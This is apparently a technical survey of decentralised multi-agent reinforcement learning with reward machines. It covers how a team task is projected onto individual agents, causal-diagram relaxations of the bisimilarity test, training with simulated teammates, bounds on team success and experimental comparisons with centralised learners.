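| State | Situation | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| u_I | Pipe leaking, door locked | Pipe to u₁, Door to u₂ |
| u₁ | Pipe closed, door locked | Door to u₃ |
| u₂ | Pipe leaking, door open | Pipe to u₃, Generator to u₄ |
| u₃ | Pipe closed, door open | Generator to u₅ |
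| u₄ | Generator started during the flood | none |
| u₅ | Task complete | none |

Agent 2 cannot see the event Pipe, so u_I merges with u₁, and u₂ merges with u₃. The event Generator now leads from the second merged state to both u₄ and u₅, so Condition 2 merges those as well, which puts the accident and the success in the same state. That state is final because it contains u₅. Agent 2's machine therefore rewards it for starting the generator as soon as the door is open, whether or not the pipe is still leaking.

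Agent 1 cannot see Generator. In its machine, the unsafe state u₄ merges with u₂, so closing the pipe still appears useful after the accident. The sequence Door, Generator, Pipe shows the result:

| Machine | Events it reads | Run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Door, Generator, Pipe | u_I → u₂ → u₄, then no transition | 0 |
| Agent 1 | Door, Pipe | {u_I} → {u₂, u₄} → {u₃, u₅} | 1 |
| Agent 2 | Door, Generator | {u_I, u₁} → {u₂, u₃} → {u₄, u₅} | 1 |

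Both agents have completed their own tasks, but the team has failed. The composition also has six reachable states and differs from the team's machine in only one transition, which allows Pipe after the generator has started too early. This difference breaks bisimilarity, so DQPRM rejects the task.

Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Communicate only when necessary*, give four conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for dividing an automaton under their version of projection. One explains this failure. Whenever two events are possible in the same state, either some agent must observe both, or the events must be possible in either order. In u₂, Pipe and Generator are both possible, no agent observes both, and the team's machine allows Pipe before Generator but not the reverse. The buttons task satisfies the condition because, although no agent observes both On2 and On3, agents 2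 and 3 may arrive at the red button in either order.

The second condition applies the same idea to events that follow one another. The third requires that the local machines together never allow a sequence that the team's machine forbids, and the fourth requires that any nondeterminism in a local machine make no difference to what can follow.

The designer could fix the Generator Task by letting agent 2 observe Pipe, but this would require more communication. Corazza and colleagues instead use a fact about the map.

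### Using what the environment makes impossible

In the Generator Task, a one-way ramp separates the pipe from the door, so agent 1 can't get back to the pipe once it has unlocked the door. The sequence Door, Generator, Pipe is therefore impossible on this map, and it should not matter that the machines differ on it. The strict test can't take this into account because it covers every sequence of events, including impossible ones.

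Corazza and colleagues express such facts in temporal-logic causal diagrams, a notation from *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023). A diagram is a graph with no cycles, whose arrows lead from causes to effects, both written as formulas about the order of events. A cause can never come later than its effect. In the paper's example, a farmer can obtain a tree by planting a seed, or try to sell the seed and buy a tree. One arrow leads from planting the seed to a tree growing at the next step. Another leads from selling the seed to never buying a tree, since no tree on offer costs less than a seed.

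The diagram for the Generator Task has one arrow and is equivalent to the formula

G(Door → G ¬X Pipe)

where G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". Thus Pipe can never follow Door.

Every such diagram has an equivalent finite automaton, called a causal automaton. The automaton for this formula has three states, q_I, q₁ and q₂. Door moves it from q_I to q₁, and Pipe moves it from q₁ to q₂. All other events leave the state unchanged. The automaton accepts a sequence if the sequence leaves it in q_I or q₁. It never leaves q₂, because no later event can undo the violation.

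Researchers first used the diagrams to speed up the training of single agents. An agent that has sold its seed can end the episode at once, because no reward can follow. Paliwal and colleagues found that this made learning converge about 1.5 times faster in a small office world and about three times faster in a larger one. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025) builds the same knowledge into the reward function without changing the optimal policy.

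For teams, Corazza and colleagues add the causal automaton C to both sides of the bisimilarity test. The task passes the relaxed test if

R ∥ C is bisimilar to (R₁ ∥ … ∥ R_N) ∥ C.

A state on either side is final only if the causal automaton also accepts. The order Door, Generator, Pipe takes C to q₂, so neither side rewards it and the two no longer differ. Of the six possible orders of the three events, only Pipe, Door, Generator still earns a reward, and both sides give it.

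Composing a machine with C requires a different rule for missing transitions. When Pipe occurs in the unsafe state u₄, the team's machine has no transition, so it must stay where it is to let C move to q₂. Corazza and colleagues define parallel composition this way throughout. However, the agents' machines need the original rule when they are composed with each other. In the buttons task, the different rule would let Red move agent 1's machine while agents 2 and 3 were still on their way, and even that task would fail the strict test.

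### Two theorems about the relaxed test

The first theorem shows that the relaxed test keeps the guarantee. If a task passes and the diagram is true of the environment, then for every sequence that can occur there, the team's machine gives a reward exactly when every projected machine does. C accepts all of these sequences, so adding it changes neither the reward from R nor the reward from the composition of the projected machines. With C added, the two are bisimilar, so they give the same reward. The bounds on the team's success rate also carry over, provided that the labelling function still divides between the agents and they still synchronise.

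The second theorem shows that the relaxed test accepts every task that the strict test accepts. Suppose R and the composition are bisimilar. Attaching the same state q of the causal automaton C to both states in each pair (u, v) gives the pair (u, q) and (v, q). Both copies of C start in the same state and read the same events, so they are always in the same state and the new pairs satisfy the definition. This argument works for any diagram, so a badly chosen one cannot make a task that passes the strict test fail the relaxed one.

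The Laboratory Task from the same paper needs another kind of fact, that two events never occur together in the environment. Two agents enter a laboratory after an accident that is either a fire or a radioactive spill. Agent 1 can detect only fire and agent 2 only radiation. The team's machine allows only one of the two accidents, but no agent observes both, so the composition also allows a fire followed by a spill. A diagram that rules out this combination removes the difference between the composition and the team's machine.

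Two slips in the paper could mislead a reader. One sentence gives the impossible order in the Generator Task as pipe then door, but the formula and the map both rule out door then pipe. In the preprint, line 2 of the second algorithm is missing a negation, so it rejects a task when the two sides of the relaxed test are bisimilar. The conference version (Corazza and colleagues) corrects this and rejects the task when they are not bisimilar.

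### If the causal knowledge is wrong

The relaxed test compares automata without using the environment, so it cannot show whether a diagram is true. Suppose agent 1 can in fact climb back up the ramp. The sequence Door, Generator, Pipe is then possible, but C still rejects it on both sides of the comparison, so the task still passes. If the door is closer than the pipe, agent 1 may learn to unlock the door first. Agent 2 then starts the generator during the flood, and agent 1 goes back to close the pipe. Each agent's own machine gives a reward of 1, but the team gets 0.

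If a diagram allows sequences that never happen, the guarantee still holds, because the test is only stricter than necessary. A diagram that forbids possible sequences can let through tasks that should fail. In the extreme case, if it forbade every successful sequence, neither side would have a final state to reach, and every task would pass.

Paliwal and colleagues assume that the diagram is the "ground truth" and leave noise and uncertainty to future work. Their diagrams are also deterministic, so an effect must always follow its cause. If an agent slips back up the ramp once in a thousand attempts, the diagram is false and the theorem no longer applies, although the slip might rarely affect the team's performance. Neither they nor Corazza and colleagues offer a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as a diagram becomes less reliable.

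A false diagram does not always lead to failure. If agent 1 also uses the diagram to end hopeless episodes during training, it will get no reward from any episode in which it unlocks the door first, so it will learn to close the pipe first, which is the safe order. This works only because the error happens to rule out the behaviour that would cause the accident. During execution, agent 1 could detect the error, because it observes both Door and Pipe and would notice one following the other. In the Laboratory Task, no single agent could detect a fire and a spill together.

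### Dividing by occurrence instead of by type

All these projections treat every occurrence of an event alike. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) argue that this is too coarse. In their Chess-Maze, a knight, a rook and a king move like chess pieces and open gates by standing on coloured plates. On one route, the team must press the yellow plate twice. The knight presses it first, because at that point only the knight can reach it, by jumping over the walls. Later, the rook presses it while the knight holds down the blue plate. If the rook's event set contains Yellow, the rook must synchronise on both presses, although the knight's press doesn't concern it.

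They therefore label each event with the state it leaves from, so that the two presses become different events. Each labelled event then gets its own automaton with three states. It is armed while the event may still be needed later, active when the event is the next possible step, and resolved when the event can no longer be needed. The automaton for Green in the buttons task is

armed –Yellow→ active –Green→ resolved

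and it ignores everything else. Klukas and Neary prove that the parallel composition of all these automata is isomorphic to the labelled version of the team's machine. Isomorphism is stronger than bisimilarity, since it matches the reachable states one to one. The construction always succeeds for the machines it covers, so a designer need not search for event sets that pass a test.

The method covers only machines with a single final state that can be reached from every state. The Generator Task does not qualify, because nothing leads out of its unsafe state. The method also has agents carry out events one at a time while the others stay idle. In the buttons task, agents 2 and 3 could not walk to the red button at the same time, although they can under DQPRM. In Klukas and Neary's benchmarks, teams trained with the method took somewhat longer to finish some tasks than teams trained with other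 methods. Klukas and Neary attribute this to the one-at-a-time execution.

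## Training each agent without its teammates

Once a task has passed the test, each projected machine defines a reinforcement-learning problem for one agent. DQPRM solves these problems separately with Q-learning. It takes the team's reward machine and each agent's local event set and local labelling function, and returns one policy per agent.

### The training loop

Each agent keeps one Q-table for every state of its projected machine. Suppose an agent is in position s and its machine is in state u. In the pseudocode that Corazza and colleagues give, a training step goes as follows:

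1. The agent chooses an action a from the table for u.
2. The environment moves the agent to s′ as if it had no teammates.
3. The local labelling function returns one event or none.
4. If no other agent shares the event, the machine reads it. If another agent does share it, the machine reads it with a fixed probability p and otherwise ignores it.
5. Q-learning updates the table for u.

With u′ for the machine's state after step 4 and r for its reward, the update is

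Q_u(s, a) ← Q_u(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′) − Q_u(s, a) ]

The update differs from ordinary Q-learning only in taking the maximum from the table for u′. This carries the value of the final reward back to earlier stages. In the buttons task, agent 1 gets no reward for pressing the yellow button, but pressing it moves the agent to the next table. Once that table contains positive values, the entry for stepping onto the button rises.

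For step 1, Neary and colleagues use softmax exploration, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much the agent explores. They set τ to 0.02. An agent that has learned the correct values and is one move from its goal then chooses the final move about 150 times as often as standing still. Ten moves from the goal, where the values are closer together, it chooses the right move about seven times as often. Varricchione and colleagues say they use the same set-up but report a temperature of 0.2, which reduces these ratios to about 1.6 and 1.2.

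Step 2 needs a single-agent version of the environment. Varricchione and colleagues construct one by averaging the team's transition probabilities over all possible teammate positions and actions, weighted equally. If the dynamics are independent, averaging leaves the agent's transition probabilities unchanged, because its teammates don't affect its movement. Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* that assuming independent dynamics is often impractical, since an agent that has finished its own part may stand in another's way.

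An episode of Neary and colleagues' Q-learning ends when the machine reaches a final state, or after 1,000 steps.

### Learning about several stages from one move

Neary and colleagues use counterfactual updates to help each agent learn more from each move. A move updates the table for the current machine state and also the tables for all the others. Suppose agent 1 has already pressed the yellow button and walks over it again. The move is useless at this stage, but in the initial state it would have counted as a press, so updating the initial state's table gives the agent more practice at the first part of its task. Agent 1's machine has three non-final states, so one move produces three updates.

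An experiment by Varricchione and colleagues suggests that the number of updates per move affects how fast an agent learns. They trained a single agent to deliver coffee and mail in a small office world, using either a hand-written machine or a smaller one generated by their software. The agent learned faster with the smaller machine under ordinary Q-learning, but faster with the larger one when it used counterfactual updates. They attribute the second result to the larger machine's four updates per move, compared with three for the smaller one.

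The method assumes that the move would have ended in the same cell whatever the state of the machine. This is true in Neary and colleagues' formal model, where an agent's next position depends only on its present position and action, but not at the edge of a coloured region. If agent 1 tries to enter the red region while it is closed, it stays where it is, and a literal counterfactual update would record the same result in the table for the stage when the region is open. Each real crossing corrects most of the error, because a learning rate of 0.8 replaces four-fifths of the old entry. A safer implementation would leave out such moves. Corazza and colleagues' pseudocode for DQPRM avoids the problem by updating only the current table.

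### From positions to local events

In a solo episode, events come only from the agent's local labelling function, which returns whatever event could be happening given the agent's own position and machine state. For agent 2 in the buttons task, this gives:

| State of agent 2's machine | Agent 2's position | Event returned | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| {u_I} | anywhere | Yellow | agent 1 |
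| {u₁} | on the green button | Green | agent 3 |
| {u₂, u₄} | on the red button | On2 | nobody |
| {u₃, u₅} | on the red button | Red | agents 1 and 3 |
| {u₃, u₅} | off the red button | Off2 | nobody |

For these functions to replace the team's labelling function L, they must reproduce its output when the agents act together. Neary and colleagues call L decomposable if each local function Lᵢ returns at most one event at a time and, for every joint position and every state of the team's machine,

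L returns e if and only if Lᵢ returns e for every agent i that shares e.

Red satisfies this condition. While agent 2 waits alone on the red button, its function returns Red because agent 3 might be there too. Agent 1's function also returns Red, wherever agent 1 is, because its position doesn't affect the red button. Agent 3's function doesn't return Red until agent 3 arrives, so all three functions return Red only when agents 2 and 3 are both on the button.

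A Meet event that occurs whenever two agents are in the same cell, anywhere on the grid, fails the condition. Each agent's function would have to return Meet in every cell, since the other agent might be there too. Both functions would then return Meet at every step, even with the agents at opposite ends of the grid. If the agents have to meet in one particular cell, the functions return Meet only there, which satisfies the condition.

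The one-event limit applies to each agent, not to the team. If agents 2 and 3 step onto the red button at the same time, the team's function returns both On2 and On3. The team's machine can read them in either order, because both orders lead from u₂ to u₅.

When L is decomposable and the agents synchronise on shared events, each agent's machine is always in the merged state that contains the team's current state. Neary and colleagues prove this by induction. At the start, each agent's merged state contains the team's initial state. If it contains the team's current state at some step, the agreed local events are exactly the team's events that the agent can observe, and reading them takes the agent's machine to the merged state that contains the team's next state.

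### Standing in for absent teammates

An agent training alone has no teammates to confirm a shared event, so whenever the local labelling function returns one, step 4 of the loop simulates the confirmation with probability p. Neary and colleagues use p = 0.3, as do Corazza and colleagues, and neither paper compares other values.

The same rule covers events that an agent can observe but does not help cause. Alechina and Logan, in *MARL with Reward Machines*, point out that the training program has to "inject" these events. Agent 1, for example, cannot cause Red. After it presses the yellow button, its labelling function returns Red at every step, and the simulation confirms it on about three steps in ten.

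Training each agent without its teammates makes its problem stationary, which means that its probabilities don't change during training. If the three agents learned side by side, agent 3 would at first almost never observe Green, because agents 1 and 2 would not yet know how to reach their buttons. As they improved, Green would come more often and sooner, so values that agent 3 had learned earlier would become wrong. In DQPRM, the chance of Green is 0.3 per step throughout training. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, for which the convergence theorem for Q-learning holds.

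Solo training also makes rewards more frequent. If three untrained agents each complete their own part of the task in one episode out of ten, independently of one another, a team reward arrives in one episode out of a thousand. An agent trained alone and rewarded for its own part gets a reward a hundred times as often.

### How long a simulated teammate takes

The number of steps until the simulation confirms an event has a geometric distribution. With p = 0.3, the mean is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 steps. Just over half of confirmations come within two steps and 97 per cent within ten. The chance that one fails to arrive within a 1,000-step episode is effectively zero.

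Real teammates are usually slower. If agent 2 needs ten steps to reach the green button and agent 3 then needs ten more to reach the red one, agent 1 waits at least 20 steps between Yellow and Red. In training, fewer than one in a thousand of its waits last more than 20 steps. Training can also make an agent wait too long. When agent 1 steps onto the yellow button with its teammates present, agent 2's labelling function is already returning Yellow, so the event occurs at once. In training, agent 1 has to stay on the button until a confirmation arrives, because the pseudocode treats all shared events alike.

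These errors do no harm in the buttons task. Agent 1's table for the waiting stage does not include elapsed time, so the agent moves to the edge of the red region and stays there whether the wait lasts three steps or 50.

The errors do matter when an agent can choose whether to rely on a teammate. Suppose it can wait for a teammate to open a door or walk around by a longer route. With discount factor γ, the expected discount for the wait is

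pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p))

At p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 this is 0.73, the same as for a walk of three steps, so the agent learns to wait at the door if the detour takes more than three steps. If the real teammate needs 30 steps, a detour of ten would have been much better. At p = 0.03, the wait would be equivalent to a walk of about 15 steps, and the agent would learn to take the ten-step detour. The right value of p depends on how the teammates behave, which nobody knows before they have been trained.

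Neary and colleagues call their approach optimistic because, in training, any shared event that an agent needs will eventually happen. The agent trains as if its teammates always turned up in the end, were equally reliable and never went to the wrong place. The same value of p can also describe very different teams. With one partner, p = 0.3 means that the partner is in place three times in ten. In the ten-agent rendezvous, nine partners would have to be in place at once, so if they came and went independently, each would have to be there 87 per cent of the time to give the same p.

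### When solo training succeeds and the team fails

Optimism can make a team fail completely even when every agent has learned its own task perfectly. For example, two agents may complete a task by meeting at either of two cells, A or B. Both agents observe both events, so each projected machine is identical to the team's machine and the task passes the bisimilarity test. The labelling function is also decomposable, because an agent's function returns "meet at A" only when the agent is at A, and likewise for B.

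If cell A is closer to agent 1 and cell B is closer to agent 2, agent 1 learns to go to A and agent 2 learns to go to B. Each succeeds in every solo episode because the simulation soon provides a partner. When the two agents act together, agent 1 waits at A while agent 2 waits at B, so they never meet.

The reward machine allows two solutions, and agents trained alone have no way to coordinate on one. Varricchione and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the machine from a single strategy for the whole team, which would include only one meeting place. They would like to allow several strategies, since this helps single agents, but they note that a team would then need a way to agree on which one to follow. A designer who writes the machine by hand can also remove all but one solution, but might remove the better one.

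### Bounds on the team's success

Neary and colleagues bound the team's success rate V using the agents' individual success rates V₁, …, V_N. The team succeeds exactly when every agent completes its part, so V cannot exceed the lowest individual rate. The chance that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of the individual failure rates, so V is at least 1 minus that sum, which equals V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1). When this is negative, the lower bound is 0.

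| Individual success rates | Lower bound | If failures were independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at 0.95, one at 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Ten agents at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| Ten agents at 0.90 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.90 |

The lower bound becomes uninformative once the agents' average failure rate reaches 1/N, which is 50 per cent for two agents, 10 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for a hundred. If ten agents each succeed in 90 per cent of episodes, the team could still fail in every episode, because exactly one agent could fail each time, with the failures spread evenly among them.

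Shared events make such a pattern unlikely, because one agent's failure tends to stop the others too. In the buttons task, agents 2 and 3 finish at Red and agent 1 finishes only after Red, so whenever agent 1 completes its part, the others have already completed theirs. V therefore equals agent 1's success rate, and the upper bound is exact. In the ten-agent rendezvous, a failure to meet stops every agent, but after the meeting each agent can fail to reach its own goal without affecting the rest.

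In the bounds, V₁ to V_N are the agents' success rates when the whole team acts together, rather than their success rates in solo training. In the example with two meeting places, both agents always succeed in solo training, so using those rates would give a lower bound of 1. When the agents act together, however, V₁, V₂ and V are all 0. A designer has to run the agents together to estimate the correct rates, and those runs measure V directly. The bounds are therefore of little use for predicting the success of a team that has never acted together.

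Varricchione and colleagues conclude from similar bounds that whether agents train individually or jointly "makes no difference to the probability of task completion". The theorem does not support this, because it relates the team's success under a given joint policy to the success of its members and does not compare the policies that the two kinds of training produce. Neary and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that the team's machine and the projected machines are equivalent descriptions of the task.

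Varricchione and colleagues also give bounds for safety tasks, in which the team must keep some condition true throughout. The team's failure rate is at least the highest individual failure rate and at most the sum of them all. If ten agents each fail 1 per cent of the time, the team fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the time. But the proof assumes that every agent observes any violation and then fails too, so when the team acts together, each agent's failure rate equals the team's and the lower bound is exact.

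### The effect of discounting

The bounds concern undiscounted rewards, so Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its part, but training with γ = 0.9 also rewards speed. For example, an agent might choose between a five-step route that works 70 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in a trap, and a ten-step route that always works. The discounted values are 0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the agent learns to take the risky route, which lowers its success rate from 100 to 70 per cent. This cannot happen on a grid without traps, because an agent that loses time there can still finish.

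Training without a discount could instead produce an agent that follows its table and stands still forever. On a grid without traps, the agent can still succeed later whichever action it takes now, so the correct undiscounted value of every action, including standing still, is 1.

The same inequalities hold for discounted values. The team finishes when its last agent does, so the team's discounted reward in any episode is the smallest of the agents' discounted rewards. But with discounting, the lower bound is nearly always uninformative. For example, two agents that are certain to finish in seven steps each have a discounted value of 0.48, so the lower bound is 0.48 + 0.48 − 1 = −0.04.

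### Ending hopeless episodes early

An agent training alone can waste much of its time in episodes it can no longer complete. In the Generator Task, if agent 1 unlocks the door before closing the pipe, the one-way ramp keeps it from going back, so it wanders with no chance of a reward until the episode ends.

Corazza and colleagues' extension, Causal DQPRM, ends such episodes at once. It pairs each state u of an agent's machine with a state q of the causal automaton, which records what the environment makes impossible. Entering the automaton's rejecting state costs a reward of −1. This does not change the best policy, because no real sequence of events leads there. (The printed formula applies the penalty on leaving the rejecting state, but the accompanying text and the example both need it on entry.)

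Before training starts, value iteration computes the largest total reward that could still follow from each pair:

V*(u, q) = max over events e of [ reward for e + V*(u′, q′) ]

where (u′, q′) is the pair that follows e. The calculation starts with every value at 0 and repeats until nothing changes. It uses only the two automata and not the grid, so for agent 1 it covers at most 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The pairs that agent 1 can actually reach are:

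| What agent 1 has done | Pair (u, q) | V* | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | {u_I}, q_I | 1 | continues |
| Closed the pipe | {u₁}, q_I | 1 | continues |
| Unlocked the door first | {u₂, u₄}, q₁ | 0 | restarts |
| Closed the pipe, then unlocked the door | {u₃, u₅}, q₁ | 0 | restarts, task complete |

In the third row, a Pipe event would complete agent 1's machine but also take the causal automaton to its rejecting state, which gives a reward of −1. Another Door event changes nothing and gives 0. The best possible total is therefore 0, and the algorithm sends the agent back to its starting position.

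Suppose an untrained agent 1 unlocks the door before closing the pipe in half of its episodes, after 50 steps, and completes its task after 100 steps in the other half. If failed episodes run for the full 1,000 steps, it needs 1,100 steps on average for each success. With early stopping, it needs 150. This advantage shrinks during training because the agent learns to close the pipe first and so has fewer hopeless episodes to stop early.

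The two algorithms also differ in when an agent restarts, which is unrelated to causal knowledge. In Corazza and colleagues' pseudocode for plain DQPRM, an agent that completes its task stays idle until the shared episode ends, so an agent that finishes after 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode would be idle for the remaining 980. In Causal DQPRM, it starts a new episode immediately. For a fair test of the causal knowledge, plain DQPRM would have to restart agents immediately too.

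Each agent can have its own causal diagram for early stopping, separate from the one that helps the task pass the relaxed test. Corazza and colleagues added one-way doors to the buttons task, along with "signal lights", cells that mark a region from which an agent can no longer reach the red button. The lights are an extra event, and the diagram records that success is impossible after it. The task can already be divided without causal knowledge, so the diagram is used only to speed up training.

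If the diagram is correct, early stopping never cuts off an episode that could still earn a reward, because V* is calculated as if the agent could bring about any event it chooses. For the same reason, early stopping lets some episodes continue when they can no longer earn a reward. For example, V* is still 1 when an agent is stuck behind a wall that is not in the diagram.

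## Measured training cost against a centralised learner

Three research groups have measured how quickly separately trained agents learn tasks described by reward machines. Only some of their experiments include a centralised learner, and only one of those experiments has more than two agents.

| Experiment | Agents | Centralised learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous (Neary and colleagues) | 2 | Yes, with the team's reward machine |
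| Rendezvous (Neary and colleagues) | 10 | None |
| Buttons (Neary and colleagues) | 3 | None |
| Generator (Corazza and colleagues) | 2 | Yes, with and without causal knowledge |
| Laboratory (Corazza and colleagues) | 2 | Yes |
| Buttons with one-way doors (Corazza and colleagues) | 3 | Yes, but only two runs |
| Buttons (Varricchione and colleagues) | 3 | None |
| Rendezvous (Varricchione and colleagues) | 10 and 25 | None |
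| WaterWorld (Varricchione and colleagues) | 2 | Yes, without a reward machine |

### Rendezvous and buttons

In the rendezvous task, all the agents must stand on one particular cell of the grid at the same time before each walks to its own goal. Neary and colleagues ran this task with two agents and with ten, and also ran the buttons task. At intervals during training, they let the whole team act on what it had learned and counted the steps it took to finish. Their plots show the median number of steps over ten runs of each experiment.

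They compared DQPRM with three other methods:

- The centralised learner uses the team's reward machine and keeps a joint Q-table for each of the machine's states.
- Independent Q-learners train side by side. Each keeps its own table and treats its teammates as part of the environment.
- Hierarchical learners also train side by side, but each has a high-level policy that picks a subtask, such as "go to the yellow button", and low-level policies that carry it out.

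The independent and hierarchical learners have no reward machine, so Neary and colleagues gave them extra memory. In the buttons task, this memory records which buttons the team has pressed. In the rendezvous task, it records whether the team has met and whether each agent has reached its goal.

With two agents, DQPRM learned a successful team policy more than ten times faster than the centralised learner, and the hierarchical learners did slightly better than DQPRM. With ten agents, DQPRM learned quickly, but neither the independent nor the hierarchical learners found a policy that completed the task within the training allowed.

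DQPRM also did best in the buttons task, where its final policy finished 20 steps sooner than that of the hierarchical learners. Neary and colleagues think this is because they had restricted the subtasks that the hierarchical learners could choose from. Agent 1, for example, could only stay out of the coloured regions, go to the yellow button or, once the red button had been pressed, go to the goal. Restricting the subtasks speeds up learning but can exclude the best policy.

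The size of the joint state space doesn't fully explain the ten-agent result. Independent Q-learning is also decentralised and its tables don't cover joint positions either, yet it failed. Ten agents almost never meet by chance, a problem that DQPRM avoids by simulating the teammates' confirmation.

The extra memory may also have worsened the other methods' results. If each agent's memory covered all ten goals, it could take 1,025 values, one before the meeting and 2¹⁰ after it. An agent's projected machine in DQPRM has only three states, because it ignores the other agents' goals.

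### The Generator and Laboratory Tasks

Corazza and colleagues ran the Generator Task 50 times. In this task, one agent must close a leaking pipe before the other starts a generator. The researchers trained the centralised learner both with and without the causal diagram, which records that agent 1 cannot return to the pipe after unlocking the door. The diagram helped even the centralised learner, but decentralised training still converged in about a tenth as many steps.

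In the Laboratory Task, agent 1 can detect only a fire and agent 2 only a radioactive spill. A conveyor belt carries both agents into the laboratory, where exactly one of these accidents has happened, each with a probability of 50 per cent. Both agents must then go to the tool for that kind of accident. An agent that detects nothing can infer that the accident is the kind it cannot detect.

This set-up technically violates the assumption of independent dynamics. If the two agents' detections were independent, a quarter of episodes would have both accidents and another quarter would have neither. Solo training can still work, because each agent only needs to encounter its own kind of accident in half of its training episodes.

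The task uses two causal diagrams, one to pass the relaxed bisimilarity test and another to speed up the training of both agents. Over 50 runs, Causal DQPRM solved the task with significantly fewer samples than a centralised controller.

Corazza and colleagues also trained a centralised learner on a three-agent buttons task, something Neary and colleagues had found impractical. Most of their experiments ran on a machine with 6.9 gigabytes of memory, but this one needed a server with 515 gigabytes. They ran DQPRM ten times and the centralised learner twice. The centralised learner did not converge within a million steps.

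That outcome gives only a lower bound on the number of training steps the centralised learner needs. On a grid of 100 cells, the joint table has 125 million entries for each state of the machine. If each step updates one entry, a million steps can reach at most 0.8 per cent of the entries for one state. Two runs are also too few to show how much the number of steps needed varies.

### Generating the machine from a logical formula

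In these experiments, a designer wrote the team's reward machine by hand. Varricchione and colleagues instead generate it from two inputs, the first of which is a coarse model of the environment. For the buttons task, the model has five states, which record the buttons pressed so far and whether agent 1 has reached the goal. Its actions are large steps such as "press green". The model also specifies which facts each agent can observe.

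The second input is a formula in alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about. The formula for the buttons task is

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ⊤ U Goal

where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that the team A has a strategy to ensure what follows, U means "until", and ⊤ is a condition that is always true. The formula therefore states that the team can eventually reach the goal. Replacing ⊤ with another condition, such as "no decoration is broken", requires the team to keep that condition true along the way.

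A program called MCMAS then searches for a strategy that makes the formula true. It considers only strategies in which an agent acts the same way in any two states it cannot tell apart. For the buttons task it finds

nothing pressed –Yellow→ –Green→ –Red→ –Goal→ finished

and this chain becomes the team's reward machine, with an extra error state for broken conditions. Merging the states that an agent cannot tell apart gives that agent's own machine. The chain has five states, compared with eight in the hand-written machine, because it treats the joint press of the red button as a single step.

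Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agents' machines together give the same reward as the team's machine on every sequence of events that can occur when the team follows the strategy. This makes the bisimilarity test unnecessary. Their guarantee is narrower than that of Neary and colleagues, which covers every possible sequence.

The user must still make sure that the coarse model is accurate, meaning that the agents can carry out each of its steps on the real grid. Varricchione and colleagues cite two other methods that need different inputs. A 2023 method by Ardon and colleagues learns the team's machine from the agents' experience. A 2024 method by Zhu and colleagues starts from a different temporal logic but handles only discrete environments.

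Agents using the generated machines trained with DQPRM for 250,000 steps on the buttons task and 150,000 on the ten-agent rendezvous, with ten runs of each. They learned about as efficiently as agents using the hand-written machines. These experiments compare two sources of reward machines, so they provide no evidence about centralised training.

A team of 25 agents also learned to complete the rendezvous in about as many steps as the ten-agent team. But MCMAS took 23 hours to generate the strategy. If the coarse model records separately whether each agent has reached its goal, it must represent 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. The exponential growth then occurs in preparation instead of training, so a count of training steps does not include it. For a task this regular, a designer could avoid the wait by writing each agent's three-state machine by hand.

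### Pursuit in a continuous space

WaterWorld has no grid. Two pursuers move around a bounded plane and capture evaders by touching them. There are three evaders, each with a fixed speed, and the pursuers' 60 sensors report the evaders' relative positions and velocities. Varricchione and colleagues set two tasks:

| Task | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Pursuer 1 captures evader 1 | Pursuer 2 captures evader 2 | Both capture evader 3 at the same time |
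| Complex | Pursuer 1 captures evader 1, and pursuer 2 captures evader 3 | They swap evaders | Both capture evader 2 at the same time |

A table cannot hold continuous positions, so the experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies. Each separately trained pursuer had 10 million steps. The centralised baseline had 20 million because the software counts a step each time any agent acts, so both arrangements allowed 20 million actions in total.

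The separately trained pursuers learned both tasks, although their performance varied. The 25th and 75th percentiles were about 500 steps from the median in the simple task and about 1,000 in the complex task. The centralised baseline never completed either task.

However, the baseline had no reward machine. It received the rewards the team's machine would give, but no record of which captures had already happened. In the complex task, pursuer 1 must chase evader 1 first and evader 3 later, and the evaders' positions do not reveal which stage the team has reached. A single agent without memory would face the same problem. The experiment shows that the method works in a continuous space, but the baseline's failure could be due entirely to its lack of memory.

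In experiments with deep networks, Shah and colleagues found that giving agents an encoding of the overall task was critical to sample efficiency.

### How fair the comparisons are

Differences in step counting cannot explain the main results. Even if two separately trained agents had to take turns in a single arena, DQPRM's step count would only double, which would reduce a tenfold lead to fivefold.

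The two-agent rendezvous is the fairest of the comparisons with a centralised learner. Both methods used reward machines, the same learning rate and the same exploration setting. The centralised learner also made counterfactual updates, so when an agent happened to reach its goal, the move counted as training for the final stage even if the team had not yet met.

Two differences remained. For each machine state, the joint table was 250 times as large as the two separate tables combined, and DQPRM trained each agent with a simulated partner. Two agents wandering at random over 100 cells are both on the meeting cell in about one step in 10,000. An agent training alone is there in one step in 100, and the simulation confirms the meeting 30% of the time, so the agent experiences a meeting about 30 times as often. That alone could account for a gap of more than ten times. The experiment cannot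 separate the effect of the smaller tables from that of the simulated partners.

Neary and colleagues give two reasons for DQPRM's advantage, neither of which concerns the size of the table: agents receive rewards more often, and they don't have to adapt to teammates who are still learning.

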